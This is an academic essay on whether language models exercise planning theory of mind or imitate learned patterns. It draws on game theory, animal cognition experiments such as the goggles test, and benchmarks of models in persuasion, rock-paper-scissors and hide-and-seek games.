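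The choice of method matters more if Grace wants Harold to find the truck. Suppose he uses the building's south door only when he thinks the truck is in the south lot. If she sees him use that door, she can reliably predict that he will go south, but urging him to use it would not help, because he would walk out and turn north. His belief about the truck sends him south, so she might tell him to look out of the south window, where he can see the truck.

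In Ho and colleagues' harder version of the problem, Grace wants to direct Harold to the food truck without tipping off Luke, who shares their office. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold would like one and Luke would not. Mentioning T-shirts does not normally lead people to food trucks, and a record of past lunches would be unlikely to suggest the plan. Grace can find it by considering how a new belief will combine with what each man wants.

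Ho and colleagues contrast a causal model of the mind with predictive models and habits. A predictive model captures which events tend to go together, so it can forecast behaviour but is not suited to choosing an intervention. A habit is an action that somebody repeats because it has worked before, and it can influence people without any forecast of what they will do. A causal model can be used both to forecast behaviour and to influence it, but it takes more computation because a planner has to search through many possible actions and compare their results. Ho and colleagues think that people use all three and save the causal model mainly for new situations.

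Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, turn this into three terms for research on language models. Associative theory of mind means predicting behaviour from cues that usually go with it. Causal theory of mind means understanding mental states as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind means using that causal understanding to plan, during an interaction, how to change what someone believes or wants. Earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) objected that most tests make the model a spectator and so measure only prediction.

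These terms do not settle whether a language model can plan in this way. Ho and colleagues define a predictive model as one that captures correlations and sequences rather than causes, so such a model is almost by definition a poor guide to intervention. The definition does not establish whether a trained network is a model of that kind. The network trained on Othello moves received only sequences, yet it developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. Ordinary text also describes many deliberate attempts to influence people and what happened next.

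Influencing another agent does not always require theory of mind, either. When Ada earned 32 points against tit-for-tat, she used a causal model of a copying rule. She needed to know that her defection would cause tit-for-tat to defect, but the rule had no beliefs or desires for her to model.

### Tit-for-tat, a sales script and a copied bluff

Tit-for-tat is a difficult case because it is good at getting others to cooperate but has no representation of them. A player who thinks ahead will cooperate with it for nine rounds out of ten, as Ada did, but tit-for-tat only stores the other player's last move and copies it. It does not choose its moves for their effect on other players, so it does not exercise influence in the sense defined here, although a person who picks tit-for-tat to encourage cooperation does.

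Against other opponents, a planner with the same payoffs would behave differently from tit-for-tat. If the opponent always cooperates, tit-for-tat earns 30 points in ten rounds, but a player who noticed the opponent's pattern could earn 50 by defecting every time. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with a cooperative partner in the last round, when a planner would defect because there is nothing left to gain from cooperating.

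Suppose a company tries the line "this price ends tonight" on randomly chosen callers and finds that it raises sales from 5 in 100 to 8 in 100. Because chance decided who heard the line, a hidden difference between callers cannot explain the increase. The employee who reads it out may not know any of this. For that employee, the line is a habit in Ho and colleagues' sense, even if someone else once planned it carefully, and callers who have already decided to buy hear the same words as those who hang up when pressed. Moore and colleagues point out that persuaders can succeed with rehearsed, general-purpose arguments, without a causal model of the person they are talking to. Language models are trained on many such arguments, so a model's success in persuading someone is weak evidence that it worked out what that person believed.

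Riemer and colleagues define theory of mind less strictly, by what an agent can do, and note that a player can respond optimally to a partner without an explicit model of that partner. This definition seems reasonable for someone who only wants to know how well a system will perform. But a system without such a model may fail in situations that its learned responses do not cover, and it may not be possible to predict those failures from its past results.

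A bluff copied from experts is harder to judge. Suppose a poker player with a hopeless hand bets 50 dollars into a pot of 100. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff makes money on average when f × 100 is more than (1 − f) × 50, which means when f is above one third. A player who has copied the bluff may make the same bet, and it will work equally well against the sort of opponent the experts faced. To distinguish copying from planning, one would have to change something that affects f, for instance by letting the opponent glimpse the cards. A planner would then stop bluffing, but so would a copier whose poker book covered that case, and poker books do advise readers not to bluff opponents who never fold. A copier can therefore act like a planner in every situation covered by good advice.

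### When both agents predict

Tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule, and Harold does not suspect that Grace has a plan. An agent is much harder to predict when it is also making predictions and wants to avoid being found out.

Suppose Ada forecasts that Ben will show heads with probability 0.7, so her best response is heads. If Ben knows her forecast, he knows that she will show heads, and he shows tails. The true probability of heads was therefore 0, and her forecast was wrong because Ben knew what it was. Every forecast except one half fails in the same way. At one half, both of her options have an expected payoff of 0, so Ben cannot work out which she will choose. That forecast can be correct, but it gives her no advantage.

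More generally, no forecasting rule is accurate against every opponent. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will play left or right, there is a possible opponent who plays left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. Nachbar (1996) observes in the working paper *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that the rule's forecast will then be wrong by at least one half in every round. Such an opponent may never turn up, however, and economists have been more interested in whether two rational players can learn to predict each other.

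The published version, *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997), gives conditions under which they have difficulty. Two players repeat a game forever and give later payoffs less weight. Each begins with a belief about the other's strategy, updates it by Bayes's rule, and plays a best response. Each also has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all strategies that need only a short memory. The theorem requires these sets to be neutral. Roughly, they must not depend on the payoffs, must treat the players and their actions alike, must not shrink when a player gets more actions, and must include trivial variants of each strategy as well as strategies that do not randomise.

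Ideally, the players' beliefs would let each learn to predict the other whenever both play conventional strategies, and each player would have a conventional strategy that is a best response. Nachbar proved that no beliefs can meet both conditions if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative). In matching pennies, the result holds however patient the players are. So each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

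Nachbar illustrates this with a small conventional set. Ada and Ben each believe that the other either tosses a fair coin every round, always shows heads or always shows tails. The obvious best response is to guess the other's strategy from the first round and then exploit it, but this response is not in the set. Suppose Ada shows heads first and Ben shows tails. Ada expects more tails, so she switches to tails for good. Ben expects more heads, so he stays with tails. The coins match from the second round on, and Ada wins every time. Ben has now seen both heads and tails from her, and coin-tossing is the only strategy he thought possible that fits. No choice is better than any other against a coin-tosser, so he has no reason to change and can lose forever while still believing that she is tossing a coin.

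Nachbar claims only that one cannot rule out learning failing in this way, not that it must fail or even probably will. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion by making the players uncertain about each other's payoffs. They start from a two-player game, such as matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has finitely many actions, and every equilibrium uses every action with positive probability. They then shift the payoffs once by small random amounts before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, may be short-sighted or patient, and can use any learning rule that relies only on the actions they observe.

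In this setting, a player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero:

(1/T) Σₜ (qₜ − pₜ)² → 0 as T grows

Here qₜ is the forecast for round t and pₜ is the probability with which the opponent intends to play the action. A player has to predict only this probability, not which action the opponent ends up playing. Foster and Young proved that for almost all small enough shifts in payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to come close to equilibrium.

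The reasoning is simplest for players who think only about the current round. If both chose a definite side and forecast well, the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched. So for both to forecast well, at least one must randomise. But a rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose matching on heads is worth 1.03 to Ada instead of 1, and she forecasts that Ben will play heads with probability q. Heads is then worth 2.03q − 1 to her and tails 1 − 2q, which are equal only if q is exactly 2/4.03, or about 0.4963. Her forecast comes from a finite record of past moves, so it can take only finitely many values in each round, while her payoffs were drawn from a continuous range. The chance of an exact match is therefore zero. Ada picks a definite side, and Ben does too for the same reason, so at least one of them has forecast badly. The proof for patient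 players is much longer, because they might coordinate through complicated strategies that do not involve randomising.

In a simple learning method called fictitious play, each player forecasts the other's next move from the frequencies of their past moves and plays the best response. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach one half, as they would in equilibrium, so an outside observer may not notice that the forecasts are wrong. Each player keeps forecasting a probability of about one half for each move, even though the other makes a definite choice in almost every round.

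These theorems still allow prediction in many cases. They do not apply to an opponent with a fixed habit, such as Ben when he simply favours heads, or to players who can talk to each other or read each other's instructions. Foster and Young recount that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. It is hard to explain why their beliefs would contain it. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies to Nachbar that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, Norman argues, rational players can learn to reach equilibrium in many games, including coordination games.

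Schelling observes that in a game of pure conflict, a player tries to keep the opponent from working out its strategy, but in a game that mixes conflict with common interest, a player often does better if the other player predicts it correctly. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and two people who want to meet gain nothing by being unpredictable.

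## What evidence could tell strategy from a learned pattern

An experimenter can tell a copied bluff from one the player worked out only in a situation where copying and reasoning lead to different moves.

### Three rival hypotheses

Suppose a language model commands a small army in a text-based game, and a larger army may attack. The model can light extra campfires to make its army look bigger, an old ruse from military history. It loses 1 point for the wood if it lights them, and 10 points if the enemy attacks. The enemy will attack with probability 0.7 if it sees an ordinary camp and 0.3 if it sees many fires.

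Under the imitation hypothesis, the model is completing a pattern: it makes the moves that are common in similar texts. It lights the fires because outnumbered commanders in stories do so.

Under the forecasting hypothesis, the model estimates how likely an attack is and picks its best response, but ignores its own effect on the enemy. It therefore puts the probability of attack at 0.7 whether or not it lights the fires. Lighting them has an expected payoff of −1 − 0.7 × 10 = −8, against −7 for not lighting them, so the model leaves them unlit to save wood.

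Under the planning hypothesis, the model predicts how the enemy will respond to each of its options. Lighting the fires is now worth −1 − 0.3 × 10 = −4, which is better than −7, so the model lights them.

| Situation | Imitation | Forecasting | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night, an attack costs 10 | Lights fires | Saves wood | Lights fires |
| Fog hides the camp | Lights fires | Saves wood | Saves wood |
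| Clear night, an attack costs only 2 | Lights fires | Saves wood | Saves wood |

When an attack causes a loss of only 2, a planner would not use the ruse, because its expected payoff is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, compared with −1.4 without it. Fires on a clear night are therefore evidence against forecasting, but distinguishing planning from imitation requires a test with either fog or the smaller loss.

Real models may not fit any of these descriptions neatly. A model might plan in one game and imitate in another. Reinforcement learning could also give a model a habit of lighting fires, which would look like imitation unless some training nights were foggy.

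### Block's lookup machine

A record of games cannot by itself prove which mechanism produced it, however many games it contains. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) made the general point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* with an imaginary machine. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

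The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

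A lookup table for a simple strategic game can be small. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the table needs one move for each sequence of moves the opponent might have made so far, which comes to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries. Such a table can reproduce any strategy that does not randomise, including the one that earned Ada 32 points against tit-for-tat.

A machine that stored every possible conversation would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour-long conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. That reply works for his purpose, but someone asking how an actual model works can ignore machines that nobody could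 build.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point and asks how strong behavioural evidence can be. If a system could pass fewer than half of all possible tests, the probability that it would pass at least three quarters of k tests drawn at random would be below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A good score can therefore be strong evidence of a general ability, which a system with limited memory cannot achieve by storing every answer. But the calculation requires random sampling, and researchers who use well-known puzzles are choosing tests that a model's training text is likely to have covered most heavily.

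In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated how long a machine that only looks up stored replies could sustain a conversation. Even if it stored one bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space, it would last about 27 seconds before it ran out of replies or took too long to fetch them. With a more realistic storage density and a radius of one mile, it would last less than six seconds.

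These limits rule out a complete table, but a model might store fewer cases and match each new one to the most similar. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a translation program that has no entry for the word "kitty". Because the word's letter pairs resemble those in "kitten", the program outputs *chaton*. Yetman argues that this is more than lookup, because the program compares the input with stored representations of its features.

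Success on novel tasks is also evidence against simple lookup. Yetman describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of numerical codes paired with colour names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent when the pairings were random. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the whole colour space, so that every pairing was wrong but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, although its training text is unlikely to have contained the rotated pairs.

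A model that isn't looking up a memorized answer could still be imitating. It could learn the general rule that outnumbered commanders light fires and apply it to armies that appear in no book. New names and settings would not expose this, so the experimenter has to vary whether lighting fires would work.

### Chimpanzees and the goggles test

Psychologists who study animals had already spent decades on a similar problem. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a later experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred food that a dominant rival had not seen anyone hide. The low-ranking chimpanzee may have worked out what the rival knew, which researchers call mind reading. Or it may have made the same choice by following a rule about visible behaviour, such as leaving food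 alone if a dominant chimpanzee was facing it. Researchers call this behaviour reading.

Careful controls can eliminate particular rules, though a sceptic can always propose a more complicated one. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game with three buckets, two of which held food. A chimpanzee and its competitor both watched someone fill one of these, but only the chimpanzee saw the other being filled. When the competitor had already chosen, out of sight, the chimpanzee tended to avoid the bucket they both knew about, since that food had probably gone. A general fear of food that a rival has looked at would not explain this, because it would apply equally when the chimpanzee chose first.

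Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that chance, learned associations or reasoning about observable things could explain every result. Heyes proposed an experiment to avoid this problem, now known as the goggles test. Chimpanzees first try on two pairs of goggles, one red-rimmed and one blue-rimmed. They can see through only one pair, but from a distance the pairs differ only in rim color. During this stage, the chimpanzees never see anyone else wear the goggles.

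Separately, the chimpanzees learn to choose the container indicated by a trainer who was in the room when someone hid the food, and to ignore a trainer who was outside. In the crucial trials both trainers stay in the room, one wearing the red goggles and the other the blue. The chimpanzees have had no chance to learn how people behave in either pair. If they trust the trainer in the see-through pair, they must be using what they learned about seeing when they wore the goggles themselves.

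Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019, *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*) ran a version with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first inspected a cloth barrier that was either opaque or see-through at close range, though both kinds looked the same from afar. It then watched a video in which a man saw another character hide an object in one of two boxes and then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the other character moved the object to the second box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the first box, where he should have expected the object to be. Apes that had found it see-through showed no such preference.

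I think this is good evidence against the simplest behaviour rules, since both groups watched the same video, but it is not overwhelming. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, the difference between the groups was modest (p = 0.033), and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues also concede that the apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, then applied a rule about how people behave when their view is blocked.

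Failure on the goggles test would have been hard to interpret too. Whiten (1998) points out in *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection* that it tests only one kind of mind reading, in which an animal projects its own experience onto another. Projection can also produce misleading success. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees predicted which of two sticks a competitor would choose when they preferred that stick themselves, but not after the researchers removed the preference. A language model playing against a copy of itself could succeed in the same way, by predicting that the opponent will do whatever it would do itself.

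*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* recommends looking for what Whiten calls an intervening variable, as the closest thing to a criterion both sides of the dispute could accept. Suppose four cues can show that a rival has seen some food, and this matters to five actions. An animal that links each cue directly to each action needs 4 × 5 = 20 rules. If every cue feeds into one internal state, such as "the rival has seen it", and that state guides every action, the animal needs only 4 + 5 = 9 rules. The more cues and actions an experiment covers, the less plausible it is that the animal relies on a separate rule for each pairing.

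Researchers cannot ensure that a language model has no prior exposure to goggles, as Heyes could with a chimpanzee, and they seldom know everything in its training text. But they can restart a model from the same point, change one sentence, and compare what it does. With some models, they can also alter the internal activations.

### Six tests and what can go wrong with them

An experimenter can change a game's payoffs but keep its story the same. In the ten-round game against tit-for-tat, suppose a player who defects alone now gets 8 points instead of 5. The familiar plan of cooperating until the last round earns 9 × 3 + 8 = 35. Cooperating in round one and then defecting in every even-numbered round earns 3 + 5 × 8 = 43, and no plan earns more. A model that keeps to the familiar plan may be imitating, or it may have planned but made an arithmetic mistake, so the experimenter should separately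 check that it can do the arithmetic. Experiments with altered games have found models both adapting and relying on familiar answers.

The campfire test in fog removes the other agent's ability to see or respond. But people have written about fog too, so a model that is only copying may stop bluffing when it reads a phrase like "the enemy cannot see you". A version closer to the goggles test would avoid such phrases. For example, the model could discover, by trying both, that messages sent through an amber channel never arrive and those sent through a violet one do. The experimenter would then check whether it stops bluffing when only the amber channel is open.

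Changing the opponent mid-game tests whether a model is tracking that particular opponent, but a very simple rule can also adapt to the change. Suppose Ada and Ben play matching pennies, and Ada gains a point when their coins match and loses one when they don't. If she keeps her choice after a win and switches after a loss, she copies Ben's previous move without forecasting his next one. When Ben shows heads 70 per cent of the time, their coins match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so she earns an average of 0.16 points a round. She earns the same average if he changes to showing tails 70 per cent of the time.

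Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, use programmed opponents whose true move probabilities they know. They score a model's forecasts separately from its winnings and compare the forecasts with simple baselines, such as the frequency of the opponent's past moves. They still warn that none of their measures identifies a model's internal algorithm.

Another test hides information that the model has to ask for. Moore and colleagues had a persuader try to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacked four of nine facts about the proposals. Learning two particular facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all the missing facts would lead it to choose a different one. In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, it had to ask, and OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance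 against a programmed target.

A persuader can ask questions out of habit, since sales scripts are full of them, so a test for strategy should check whether its later messages depend on the answers. To rule out success through rehearsed rhetoric, Moore and colleagues used a target that responded only to relevant facts, answered questions truthfully and never volunteered information.

Another test gives the model a choice that leaves it worse off at first and benefits it only through the other agent's reaction, like using wood for the campfires. The main confound is that developers train assistants to be helpful, so a model may give points to a partner out of habit, without planning to get them back. Offering the same choice in the last round helps separate habit from planning, because a model planning only to maximize its own points will stop giving when its partner can no longer return them.

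Finally, researchers can alter an internal belief and see whether the model's action changes, much as Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc inside the Othello network. Suppose the model is playing as Ada, and researchers find activations that seem to encode the probability that Ben will show heads. If they raise that probability, the model should choose heads, but it would also do so if the edit had simply made the word "heads" more likely. To distinguish these explanations, they can repeat the edit with the model playing as Ben, who wins when the coins differ. If the model now predicts heads from Ada, it should choose tails. An edit that produces heads in one role and tails in the other is much more likely to have changed a belief that the model uses. Such interventions have so far changed models' choices in some games, though not always in the way a best response requires.

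### How much a test should change one's mind

Bayes's rule shows why some of these tests are worth more than others. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose someone starts with even odds between strategy, meaning planning through the other agent's response, and imitation. They expect the model to bluff with probability 0.8 if it is using strategy and 0.6 if it is imitating. The model bluffs. The probability of strategy is now

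(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The bluff has barely helped, because an imitator would probably have bluffed too. The experimenter then arranges things so that the opponent cannot see the bluff, and the model stops bluffing. Suppose this has probability 0.7 under strategy and 0.1 under imitation. The probability of strategy rises to

(0.57 × 0.7) / (0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90

If the model had kept bluffing, which has probability 0.3 under strategy and 0.9 under imitation, the figure would have fallen to about 0.31.

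The jump to 0.90 depends heavily on the 0.1 chance that an imitator stops. Someone who thinks the training text contains plenty of advice about unseen bluffs might put that chance at 0.5, and would reach only 0.65. Even if sceptics and proponents agreed completely about what a model did, much of their disagreement could remain, because they differ over how much an imitator could do.

Repeating the easy test doesn't help much either. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a planner finds bluffing worthwhile in this game, and a 0.6 chance that an imitator has picked up the habit. A planner that finds bluffing worthwhile will bluff every time, and so will an imitator with the habit. After the first bluff, the next ten are therefore certain in either case, and the probability of strategy stays at 0.57. If each bluff were independent evidence, ten more would raise it to about 0.96.

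## Forecasting an opponent and acting on the forecast

Early tests of theory of mind in language models came from child psychology. In the best-known one, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look for it in the basket. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like this to language models and circulated the results in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The psychologist Tomer Ullman published *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* the same year.

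A trivial alteration might make the basket and the box glass. Sally can then see the marble as soon as she comes back, so a model that still answers "basket" is probably completing a familiar story. Xie and colleagues cite Ullman's paper as evidence that small changes to a scenario can alter a model's performance. Newer models may be less affected by such changes, since *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes their answers more robust. But even a model that gets every version right has only made a forecast, because the story ends before the model has to act on it.

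### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues built their experiments around the difference between predicting a partner (literal theory of mind) and adapting to one (functional theory of mind). They score literal theory of mind by comparing the actions a model predicts with the actions its partner takes, which in their games gives a percentage of correct predictions. They score functional theory of mind by regret, the payoff a player lost by not playing the best available strategy. Over T rounds it is

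regret = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

where rₜ is what the player earned in round t and rₜ* is what the best strategy against that partner would have earned. Other researchers use the term differently. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), an agent has functional theory of mind if it behaves as though it models what others know and want, updates those models and acts on them.

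In Riemer and colleagues' first experiment, a language model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers asked the model for its move and, in a separate prompt, for a prediction of the opponent's move. They also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the move that beats its own prediction.

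The table includes a simple program that learns by trial and error and uses no language model. Llama 2 and Mixtral are ordinary language models from 2023, and the DeepSeek model is a small reasoning model that the researchers later tested the same way.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
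| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The best reply to a fixed opponent wins 1 point in every round, so a regret of 0.97 means that Llama 2 70B earned about 0.03 points a round. Choosing at random would have earned 0. The last column follows almost directly from the predictions. A player who acts on a wrong prediction either ties, earning 1 point less than a win, or loses, earning 2 points less. If ties and losses are equally common, the average shortfall is 1.5 points, and wrong predictions in 3.2 per cent of rounds produce a regret of 0.048.

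Riemer and colleagues noticed that the models they first tried chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That is both the game's Nash equilibrium and the textbook strategy, so it fits the imitation hypothesis well.

The models may not have made a forecast when they were choosing a move. To test this, Riemer and colleagues put the model's own prediction into the prompt that asked for its move. For Mixtral, in a question-and-answer format, this lowered regret from 0.88 to 0.64 a round, while following the predictions would have lowered it to 0.12. They also told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the opponent's next move, which meant it needed only the rules of rock-paper-scissors, not theory of mind, to choose its own. It still lost 0.24 points a round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward.

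The DeepSeek model had the opposite problem. Its play was better than its predictions. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and wonder whether training a model to reason makes it worse at prediction. The model may instead have repeated whatever had just won, which beats a fixed opponent without any forecast. That strategy would do poorly against an opponent who copies the model's last move, because after winning with paper the model would play paper again and tie. The model did have a regret of 0.91 a round in rock-paper-scissors against tit-for-tat-style partners. But random play would have produced a similar figure, and the model did very well with such partners in a coordination game, so this explanation is only a guess.

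All of these models are old and much weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence of what a language model can do today. They do show that a model's predictions and its winnings have to be measured separately.

### Hide-and-seek against an opponent with known beliefs

*Observer, Not Player* (2025) objects that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in one number. Xie and colleagues try to separate some of these with a hide-and-seek game equivalent to matching pennies. The seeker, like Ada, wins when the choices match, and the hider, like Ben, wins when they differ.

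The opponents are computer programs. Some follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. Others model the player. ToM0 learns how often the player chooses each action. ToM1 models the player as a ToM0 learner and predicts what it would do next, and ToM2 allows for the player being either ToM0 or ToM1.

Xie and colleagues know both q, the probability that the opponent is about to choose action 1, and b, the probability that the opponent gives to the *player* choosing action 1. They can therefore score a language model's reports of the opponent's belief as well as its forecasts and winnings. They score the forecasts and belief reports by average squared error, which they compare with the error of always guessing 0.5.

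A player can do well with poor forecasts, and a forecast may be useful even if its error is larger than that of a constant guess. Suppose Ada is the seeker and Ben will show heads with probability 0.7. Any forecast above 0.5 leads her to show heads, which is her best response. A forecast of 0.99 therefore leads to the right choice, although its squared error is 0.29², or about 0.084. A constant guess of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.04 but gives her no reason to prefer either side.

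Xie and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good replies. Playing as a seeker against ToM2, the model went from losing an average of 13.5 points per 50-round match to gaining 2.3. Another version, which was also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next action, improved too. But its forecasts on six recorded matches were worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

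They then trained the model directly on the opponents' true probabilities. Its error fell to about 0.012 when the prompt specified the opponent's type and settings, but was 0.052 when the prompt gave only the history of play. Leaving the type and settings out of half the training examples reduced the error by about a third compared with continued training that always included them, although forecasts against ToM0 got worse.

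The most informative tests used GPT-5.4, a far stronger model from OpenAI. It forecast the opponent's next action from records of ten-round matches, so its answers could not affect what the opponent did. When the prompt included the exact rules by which the opponent updates its beliefs, GPT-5.4 came within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions, so it can evidently do the calculation when given the method.

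Without the rules, GPT-5.4 did much worse. Across 24 matches, its forecasts had an error of 0.064, or 0.059 when it also had to report what the opponent believed, a difference that could easily be chance. Its reports of the opponent's belief had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess of 0.5. After taking square roots, this means the reports were typically off by about 0.16 and the constant guess by about 0.11. The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, because a predictor trained on other matches with the same opponents had a forecast error of only 0.019. However, GPT-5.4 had no such training.

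Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief in place of its own estimate. The model chose the best available action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3 per cent), up from 36 (66.7 per cent). When they instead supplied beliefs taken from other matches, it chose worse than it had with its own estimates. GPT-5.4 was therefore responding to the content of the belief, not merely to the presence of a number.

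These 54 decisions come from only six matches, nine from each, and decisions within a match are not independent. Using the correct belief also takes very little reasoning, because in both roles the best choice is the action the opponent does not expect. If the opponent is hiding and expects the player to choose action 1, it will lean towards 0, so the player should choose 0 to match it. If the opponent is seeking and expects action 1, it will lean towards 1, so the player should choose 0 to avoid it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule of this kind could explain the improvement.

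In another test on six matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best response to its stated forecast in all 54 decisions, in each of three prompt formats. When an untrained Qwen2.5-7B played the seeker, the reply it called best suited its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, fewer than expected from a coin toss. Xie and colleagues caution that a written forecast can agree with a written choice without having caused it. In live matches, asking GPT-5.4 to write down a prediction and a best reply before choosing raised its result as a hider by 9 points a match, but its gain as a seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. These live matches probably understate what GPT-5.4 can do, because its reasoning was switched off.

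Llama 2 made good forecasts but did not act on them, whereas GPT-5.4 acted on forecasts that were often poor. The opponents explain part of the difference. A few rounds are enough to recognize an opponent that always plays rock, but ToM2 keeps changing its play as it learns about the player. The impossibility that Foster and Young proved for rational players does not explain GPT-5.4's results, since the trained predictor shows that these opponents are fairly predictable.

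Researchers also study opponent modelling by looking for a rule that reproduces a model's choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fits cognitive models to repeated games, and *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) searches for such rules automatically. The search draws on 90,000 rock-paper-scissors choices from each of four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, against 15 programmed opponents. Xie and colleagues point out that a rule can fit a model's choices well without being the computation that produced them.

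### Reading a model's beliefs from its activations

A model's written forecast may not reflect all the information it has about an opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) reported with what a probe could read from their activations. The models were prompted to answer with only their move.

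The researchers used three games:

- In a repeated game with two actions, A and B, the opponent chose A with the same probability in every round. The model saw the payoffs and the record of play, and had to infer the probability.
- In a poker game with three players and twenty numbered cards, the model had to infer the other players' cards from their bets.
- In The Chameleon, a party game, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who did not know it.

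For each game, Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before the model chose its action, and tested them on held-out games. They also asked the model the same questions in words. In four of five comparisons, the probe's answer was closer to the truth than the model's. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

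An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model computed it, because the probe may have done part of the computation itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked this for Llama 3.1 70B by training the same kind of linear predictor directly on the payoffs, past actions and other facts in the prompt.

For the opponent's strategy, this predictor did almost as well as the probe. That makes sense, since a linear predictor can come close to counting how often the opponent chose A. For the Nash equilibrium it did no better than chance, while the probe did much better. Suppose a player in a zero-sum game earns a or b by choosing A, depending on the opponent's action, and c or d by choosing B. When the equilibrium is mixed, the player should choose A with probability

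(d − c) / (a − b − c + d)

and no weighted sum of the four payoffs equals this ratio. The model had therefore probably computed something about the equilibrium that was not in the prompt. For the opponent's strategy, however, the probe may have done little more than count past moves.

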